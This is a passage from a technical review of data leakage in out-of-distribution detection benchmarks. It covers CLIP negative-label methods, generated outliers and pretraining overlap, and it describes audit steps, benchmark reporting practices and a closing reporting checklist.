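Here a low score marks an outlier. Suppose a viceroy photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to the ID name "monarch butterfly" and 0.30 to "viceroy butterfly", with no other names considered. If the list contains only the ID name, $S$ is 1. With both names and $\tau = 0.01$, $S$ falls to $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.12. With both names and $\tau = 1$, $S$ would be about 0.495, because the exponentials are nearly equal.

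Jiang and colleagues measured how much the true class names help, using ImageNet-1K as ID data and the same CLIP model throughout. SUN is another collection of scene photographs. FPR95 here is the share of outliers accepted as ID.

| Names added to the ID names | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 92.3% | 90.3% | 86.1% | 90.8% | 43.9% |
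| 10,000 random WordNet words | 98.0% | 93.9% | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 34.7% |
| 10,000 words chosen by NegLabel | 99.5% | 95.5% | 91.6% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 25.4% |
| True names of the test classes | 99.6% | 98.4% | 94.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 14.7% |

The first row is MCM, which uses the top probability among the ID names, so it differs from the other rows in both its score and its word list. The last two rows use nearly the same score, though NegLabel also splits its words into 100 groups and averages the results. With the same images and the same CLIP model, replacing dictionary words with the true names cut the share of accepted outliers by about two-fifths. The replacement made almost no difference on iNaturalist, where NegLabel was already close to perfect.

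The names help only at a suitable temperature. With the original $\tau = 1$, the true names gave an average AUROC of 84.9%, worse than using no outlier names.

Jiang and colleagues call the last row an "oracle situation" and leave it out of their main comparison. Galil and colleagues object that Fort and colleagues' rule requires knowing the outlier classes in advance. Both objections are right for a benchmark of unknown outliers, but the rule is still reasonable for a developer who knows which outliers will appear, such as the maker of a plant app who adds "cat" and "coffee cup" as outlier classes.

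### Whether dictionary words match the test classes

For each noun and adjective in WordNet, NegLabel measures the distance between the word's embedding and those of all the ID names, then takes the 5th percentile of these distances. With 1,000 ID names, this is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest name. NegLabel keeps the 10,000 words with the largest 5th-percentile distances. It doesn't use the test outliers to choose these words, but it also has no step that filters out their names.

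NegLabel's list could include the names of test outlier classes. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, so every SSB-hard class is in the pool from which NegLabel chooses. The distance rule may not discard the names of near outliers, even though they resemble ID names, because it ignores about 49 of the closest ID names. A word that resembles a handful of butterflies and nothing else in ImageNet-1K could still make the list. Some Textures class names, such as "striped" and "dotted", are ordinary adjectives.

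The same gap in the rule lets in words that belong to the ID classes. *NegRefine* (2025) points out that negative labels can include subcategories of an ID class, and that CLIP tends to score a specific name higher than a general one. An ID image then matches the negative label better than its own class name, and the detector wrongly flags the image as OOD. The selection also picks names of people and places from WordNet too often. These mistakes lower the benchmark score, so they can partly hide any gain from overlap with the test classes.

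Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the word list may cover the test classes. They consider this fair if the list is large enough, and compare it to testing zero-shot models on tasks whose data they may have been trained on. But they don't count how many test class names are in the list or test the method without them. An experiment could remove every test class name and its synonyms, then compare the result with removing the same number of unrelated words. This would be easy to run because NegLabel fixes its word list before it scores any images.

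In another of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a list of 100 random words reached 96.1% on iNaturalist, compared with 94.6% for MCM. So short a list can't name many of the test classes, so negative labels can help somewhat without matching them exactly. The source of the words matters a lot, however. When Jiang and colleagues chose the negative labels from English Wikipedia titles instead of WordNet, AUROC fell to 88.2% on average and to 73.4% on Textures. When they again used nouns and adjectives, but from a different English word list, the figures were 92.8% and 87.8%. The low Textures result would make sense if descriptive words help there because they match its classes, but Wikipedia titles also did worse on the other three datasets, so much of the drop could be because they make poor negative labels in general.

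### Names proposed by language models

Other methods ask a model to suggest the names. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called EOE, which sends a language model requests such as "Give three categories that visually resemble a horse". EOE adds the answers to CLIP's list and scores each image using both the ID names and the suggested ones.

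EOE's class names may match test classes more often than dictionary words do, because EOE and near-OOD benchmarks both use classes that resemble the ID classes. A language model may also have trained on web pages that list the benchmark's classes. In the street-scene experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, 20 of ChatGPT's 90 proposals were also in the test sets, which gives a rough idea of how often matches occur by chance. Those matches made little difference, but the names were used only to make training images, so the result may not hold for a detector that compares names directly with test images.

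ZOC generates candidate names from each test image with a captioning model, so its names can depend on the test outliers themselves, much as in methods that adapt during testing. Jiang and colleagues built a larger version for ImageNet-1K. They used LLaVA, a model that describes images, to list the objects in each picture, then used ChatGPT to remove words that resembled ImageNet names. The average AUROC was only 81.8%, nine points below MCM, despite the method's access to the test images. Jiang and colleagues explain that a caption for an ID image often contains a synonym of its class name, which then counts as evidence that the image is an outlier.

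Some methods, such as CLIPN, don't need outlier names. CLIPN trains an extra text encoder to understand prompts containing "no", and reached 93.1% on the four datasets above, about a point below NegLabel. Matching class names can't explain this result, although CLIPN still benefits from CLIP's pretraining and the additional data used to train the encoder.

### Generated outliers

Training on generated pictures avoids collecting real outliers, but the generator's own training data then matter. Most early methods trained the generator on ID data alone (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*). Such a generator has no information about the test outliers to pass on. Its usual problem is that some of its "outliers" look like ID classes and make the classifier unsure about those classes.

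Zheng and colleagues try to limit this damage with a method called ATOL. A generator turns lists of random numbers into images, and ATOL divides the possible lists into two regions that don't overlap. Images from one region serve as artificial ID data and images from the other as artificial outliers. A training penalty makes the generator preserve distances between lists, which should keep the two kinds of image apart. The classifier learns to separate them, while ATOL aligns the classifier's features for artificial ID images with those for real ones. Compared with an earlier generator-based method, ATOL lowered average FPR95 by 12 points on CIFAR-10, 18 on CIFAR-100 and 21 on ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues also found it competitive with methods that train on real outliers.

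A generator trained on web images and captions can draw a viceroy on request, because it has probably trained on pictures of viceroys. LAPT, another method in the survey by Li and colleagues, expands its list of names with NegLabel, then gets training pictures from web search and a text-to-image generator. If one of the names matches a test class, the detector trains on pictures of that class. This is ordinary class overlap, even though nobody chose a dataset that contained the class.

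### What a fair rule would require

The argument for treating pretraining exposure as leakage is that it breaks the rule already applied to auxiliary outliers. If photographs labelled "viceroy" may not appear in the auxiliary set, it seems arbitrary to allow them in pretraining. Readers usually take a high score to mean that the detector can recognise something it never trained on, but the score no longer shows this if the photographs were used in pretraining.

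The counterargument is that a deployed detector will have the same broad knowledge. A plant app built on CLIP can draw on what CLIP learned from millions of pictures of cats and coffee cups, so a benchmark that denied it this knowledge would underestimate the app. Jiang and colleagues' comparison with zero-shot classification is part of this argument. Everyone can also download the same model, so exposure need not favour one method over another.

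Which argument is stronger depends on the outliers the detector will encounter in use. A benchmark made entirely of web photographs may predict the detector's performance in a plant app fairly well. The detector could do much worse in a factory where most of the outliers are unfamiliar defects, and the benchmark score alone would not show how much worse.

Giving every method the same pretrained model removes the most obvious unfairness. Jiang and colleagues did this in their main comparison, where the energy score on a fine-tuned CLIP reached 91.5% and NegLabel reached 94.2%, so CLIP's pretraining alone can't account for the difference. But a method that uses outlier names can use more of what CLIP learned about the test classes than other methods can, so the ranking might still change on unfamiliar outliers.

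A workable rule would treat the sources differently according to how much control developers have over them. Labelled collections such as ImageNet-21K have class lists, so a benchmark can require developers to remove the test classes before pretraining, or else rank the network only against others with the same exposure. Developers cannot realistically remove the test classes from web-scale pretraining data, so a benchmark can reasonably require instead that all compared methods start from the same weights and that nobody describes the test outliers as unseen.

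Word lists and image prompts are easy to control. Developers should choose them using only the ID class names, without looking at the test classes, and publish them. If they claim the detector recognises new classes, they should also report its score with names that match test classes removed from the list. Images generated from class names should follow the same rule as any other auxiliary set.

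None of this would show how a pretrained model handles something absent from its training. Li and colleagues list leakage from pretraining as an open problem and suggest testing in specialised domains, which web images are less likely to cover. Another option is to choose outliers by date, as Fort and colleagues' bacteria benchmark does, and test on products or species that became known only after the pretraining data were collected. Such a test set would have to be replaced regularly, because later models may train on it.

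## Checking a result for leakage and reporting it

A reviewer can begin checking for leakage without the detector, using the table of scores and the description of the data that are usually available. The first checks below need only documentation and image files, and the later ones need the detector's scores or a new training run.

### Sources and duplicates

Start by listing every outlier source with its role: pretraining, auxiliary, validation or test. Include word lists and generated images. Then measure how much of each test set has an origin in common with the training data. If $C_{test}$ is the set of patients, recordings or classes behind the test outliers, and $C_{train}$ is the same for training, the overlap is

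$$\rho = \frac{|C_{test} \cap C_{train}|}{|C_{test}|}.$$

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, calculated this ratio for models that answer questions about microscope slides. The task is not OOD detection, but the slides have codes that identify the patient and the institution, which makes overlap easy to trace. In the WSI-Bench benchmark, 83.1% of the test patients were also in the benchmark's own training set. In another benchmark, WSI-VQA, the training and test sets shared no patients, but every institution in the test set also appeared in training, which checking patients alone would have missed.

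This check depends on good records. Zhang, Kang and colleagues left out collections without patient codes. They also left out the data used to pretrain the image networks, which is rarely public.

The next step is to search for duplicates. File hashes, or checksums, find exact copies but miss an image that someone has resized or saved again. A perceptual hash describes the rough pattern of light and dark, so it usually stays nearly the same after such changes. Embeddings from a pretrained network can also find crops and recoloured copies. A reviewer can then pair each test outlier with its most similar training outlier, sort the pairs by similarity, and look through them from the most similar down until duplicates stop appearing.

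No single similarity threshold suits every network. Zhang, Kang and colleagues compared 6,756 slides using two networks. These are the average cosine similarities:

| Pair of slides | CONCH-v1 | TITAN |
|---|---|---|
| Different institutions | 0.664 | 0.233 |
| Same institution, different patients | 0.847 | 0.739 |
| Same patient | 0.936 | 0.902 |

A similarity of 0.7 is unremarkable with CONCH-v1, but with TITAN it suggests a shared institution. Embeddings can therefore reveal an undocumented common source. They can also mislead, because institutions may contribute different kinds of tissue, and slides of similar tissue will look alike wherever they come from. Embeddings are best taken from a network that was not trained on the auxiliary outliers, since OE itself can pull new outliers towards them.

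### Class names and borderline images

A duplicate search won't reliably find class overlap, so also compare the training and test classes in WordNet, searching in both directions.

WordNet omits some relationships between classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, give the example of "police dog", an ImageNet class that mostly shows German shepherds, although WordNet doesn't place it above or below any other dog class. They were checking test outliers for ID objects, but the same omissions can hide overlap between auxiliary and test outliers.

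Someone therefore has to look at the images. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein displayed a classifier's five most likely ID classes beside each image. To check an auxiliary set, a researcher could do the same with a classifier trained on the test outlier classes.

Inspecting a sample can miss leakage. If 400 random auxiliary images show no test classes, the true share of images that do could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. That would be 7,500 images in a set of one million, and ten were enough to raise a score in the experiments by Fort and colleagues.

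### Gains on each test set and a corrected score

To check for leakage, researchers can compare the detector, on each test set separately, with one trained without outliers. Leakage is a possible explanation if the gain from training with outliers is much larger on test sets that overlap with the training outliers.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) shows why an average isn't enough. The benchmark tests whether a system can find unexpected objects in road photographs by scoring every pixel. "Maximized entropy" trains a model to give flat outputs on outliers, much as OE does, and SynBoost also uses outlier data. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are close to average precision.

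| Test set | MSP | SynBoost | Maximized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0% | 56.4% | 85.5% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7% | 70.3% | 85.1% |
| LostAndFound, known classes removed | 30.1% | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| LostAndFound, Fishyscapes validation set | 5.6% | 64.9% | 44.3% |

Maximized entropy leads by 29 points on RoadAnomaly21 and trails by 21 on LostAndFound. A reviewer should ask whether its training outliers include the kinds of object found in RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21. Object size probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the obstacles in RoadObstacle21 are about as small as those in LostAndFound. But the sets also differ in weather, road surface and variety of objects, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but is not by itself evidence of leakage. Comparing scores across sets also misses leakage that raises every score by a similar amount.

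If the overlap affects only part of a test set, a reviewer can correct the score. Suppose a paper reports an AUROC of 0.92, and 30% of the test outliers belong to classes in the auxiliary set. The detector scores 0.99 on those. AUROC on a mixture of outliers is a weighted average, so the score on the rest is

$$\frac{0.92 - 0.30 \times 0.99}{0.70} = 0.89.$$

The published figures are rounded, so the true value could be between 0.88 and 0.90. A researcher who has the individual scores can compute AUROC on the clean 70% without the formula.

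The baseline score should also be split between overlapping images and the rest. If a detector trained without outliers scores 0.90 on the overlapping images and 0.87 on the rest, or 0.879 overall, the reported gain is 0.041. The gain is 0.09 on the overlapping images but only 0.02 on the rest, so about two-thirds of the reported gain comes from the overlap.

Even 0.89 may be too high. The correction removes the overlapping classes from the score, but the detector still trained on them and may have learned features that help it detect related classes. For example, training on photographs of apples could make pears easier to detect. The remaining outliers could also share a source with the auxiliary set.

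### Retraining and testing on a different source

Retraining without the suspect classes is a stronger check because it removes their influence on every test image. It needs the same control as the street-scene experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a second model trained with an equal number of unrelated classes removed instead.

Both versions need several training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a one-point drop could easily be due to chance. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to about 0.45 points. That many runs is often practical for OE, which can start from a trained classifier and continue for only a few epochs. But if that classifier was pretrained on the suspect classes, removing them from the auxiliary set removes only part of the exposure.

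Retraining on fewer classes from the same collection doesn't remove source traces. One way to check for them is to test on outliers from a collection that differs from the auxiliary set in its cameras, websites or processing. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how much processing can matter. One of its test sets consists of street photographs with objects from the web pasted in, and the researchers planned to replace it every three months. Between March and June 2019, they also improved how they blended the objects into the scenes.

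The best detector in March, which scores pixels by the density of their features, fell from an average precision of 78.9% to 41.9%. A classifier trained on leftover "void" regions rose from 52.9% to 56.8% and overtook it. The objects were also new, but Blum and colleagues attribute the drop to the change in processing. This was not leakage, because the density detector had not trained on outliers, but it shows that a high score can depend on details of image processing that you could not find by checking a list of classes.

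A low score on a new source may only mean that its outliers are harder to detect. Testing a detector trained without outliers on the same images helps to check this.

### ID objects among the test outliers

An OOD test set can also contain objects from the ID classes. This differs from leakage and usually lowers scores, because a detector that correctly recognises an ID object loses points for accepting the image.

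Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of twelve outlier sets for ImageNet-1K classifiers. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases. These are some of the results:

| Test outliers | Images with ID objects |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' benchmark | 38.2% |
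| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping classes, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. Others are incidental, such as a zebra in a picture labelled "striped". Filtering by class name can catch the first kind but not the second.

The errors can penalise better models. In one example, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road. "Pole" is an ImageNet-1K class, but the benchmark counted the answer as a mistake. A weaker network had low confidence on the same image, which the benchmark counted as a correct rejection.

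Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein then removed the ID images from their samples and tested a vision transformer again. The share of outliers it accepted on Species fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 with Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the share fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The contaminated sets had therefore made both detectors look worse and the difference between them look smaller.

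The size of the effect depends on the detector. If a detector treated the ID images in SSB-hard like any other ID images, its AUROC on them would be 50%, and its overall AUROC could not exceed 79.2%. In practice, detectors often reject images that contain ID objects. NegLabel scored 91.6% on Places, where the same calculation gives a limit of about 70%. Even if it was perfect on the clean images, it must have averaged about 86% on those with ID objects, so part of its score came from rejecting many images that contain ID classes.

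Training on outliers can increase this undeserved credit. ImageNet-21K has a class for pickles, which overlaps with "cucumber" in ImageNet-1K. A detector that trains on pickles as outliers will learn to reject them, and if the test set also labels pickles as outliers, those rejections will count as correct. In that case contamination and leakage both raise the score.

As a replacement, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed or might show an ID object. They argue that a clean and difficult test set requires such inspection, because automatic filtering would need a detector that already solves the problem.

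OpenOOD v1.5 has two near-OOD test sets for ImageNet, NINCO and SSB-hard, so the NINCO score is worth reading separately from the near-OOD average. NINCO's creators checked it for ID objects but not for overlap with any auxiliary set. More than half of its classes come from Species, whose pictures come from iNaturalist, so a developer who trains on iNaturalist photographs still has to compare them with NINCO's images.

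### A trained class labelled as an outlier

An AUROC well below 0.5 often means that something is wrong with the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents where memos served as the outliers, even though the data used to train the network and fit the detector included memos. Retraining the network raised the AUROC to 0.911. Keeping the original network and using advertisements, a class it had never trained on, as the outliers gave 0.936.

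The paper turns this into a test that needs no retraining of the network. It compares two results:

- **A supervised classifier** that learns from labelled examples to separate the ID data from the supposed outliers. For memos, its AUROC was 1.000.
- **Ordinary detectors** fitted only on ID data, using Mahalanobis distance or distance to the nearest neighbours. For memos, the better of the two averaged 0.634.

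The test flags possible leakage if the supervised AUROC is at least 0.95 and the best ordinary detector's AUROC is below 0.65. A network easily separates a class it has trained on, but a detector fitted on that class does not score it as unusual.

The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Both misses involved cats. A more reliable version removes the suspect class from the data used to fit the detector and leaves the network unchanged. In the 20 matched cases, the best detector scored between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class included and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. On the memos that prompted the work, however, the test raised an alarm in only two of five runs when it used the network's ordinary features, so a clean result doesn't rule out a leak.

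The audit of 24 benchmark pairs covered 12 combinations of ID and outlier datasets, each with two kinds of network. It raised one false alarm, for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. A vision transformer on the same datasets did not trigger a false alarm.

The audit is less reassuring about other faults. One of its outlier sets for CIFAR-10 was STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Nearly all of those images are ID by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein's definition. The test did not flag this overlap because the detectors still scored STL-10 images as fairly unusual, with AUROCs of about 0.8, presumably because of how the images look rather than what they show.

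The test also cannot find overlap between auxiliary and test outliers, because it checks for ordinary detectors that do unexpectedly badly and such overlap makes a detector do unexpectedly well. All the detectors in the study were fitted only on ID data, so there was no auxiliary set.

### How benchmarks mark the use of outlier data

Three public benchmarks tell readers which methods use extra outliers, in different amounts of detail.

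In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues group the methods in the main results table, with a separate group for those that train with outlier data, and put the best result in each group in bold. Readers can still compare across groups. On CIFAR-10 far-OOD, for example, OE scored 96.0% with outlier data, and LogitNorm scored 96.7% without it. The table also gives standard deviations over the training runs, except on ImageNet-1K.

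Fishyscapes has one column for methods that require OOD data and another for those that require retraining. The first column also covers uses of OOD data other than auxiliary training. Blum and colleagues tested three versions of their density detector and marked only one in that column, the version that used a small validation set with outliers to fit its weights.

The organisers keep most of the test data hidden because, if the ID data and the outliers are both public, nobody can tell from the score whether a method detects outliers in general or has learned to separate those two datasets. Participants therefore submit a program, which the organisers can run on test images created after submission. The public validation images are for tuning only.

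SegmentMeIfYouCan also marks methods that require OOD data. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, describe its obstacle track as widely used. Chan and colleagues let participants choose their own training data. They define OOD data as anything whose labels differ in meaning from the ID classes, which come from the street-scene dataset Cityscapes. They publish the test images but keep the labels private.

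Private labels make it harder to train on the test set directly, but they don't prevent class overlap. The obstacles include stuffed toys and sleighs, and the definition would allow a participant to train on other pictures of both. That method would get the same tick as one trained only on unrelated objects. A tick is a useful warning, but a reader also needs the names of the auxiliary datasets and the list of classes removed from them.

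### Checklist

**Data**

- Name every outlier source, including pretraining data, and say what role it played.
- Report overlap by item, class and source, and by patient or recording where those exist.
- Publish the removal list, the final file list and the code that produced them.
- State how many images someone inspected by hand, and how many contained a test class or an ID class.

**Experiments**

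- Choose settings and checkpoints without using the test outliers.
- If any overlap remains, give the score with and without the affected test images.
- Where possible, retrain without the suspect classes, and compare this with removing the same number of unrelated ones.
- Include at least one test source unlike the auxiliary set.
- Investigate any AUROC below 50% before blaming the detector.

**Results**

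- Put methods with and without outlier data in separate tables, or mark them clearly.
- Name the auxiliary set beside each method that used one.
- Give the score for every test dataset as well as the average.
- Report several training runs with their standard deviation.
- Say which definition of FPR95 the figures use.
- Report classification accuracy on the ID data, since training on outliers can lower it.
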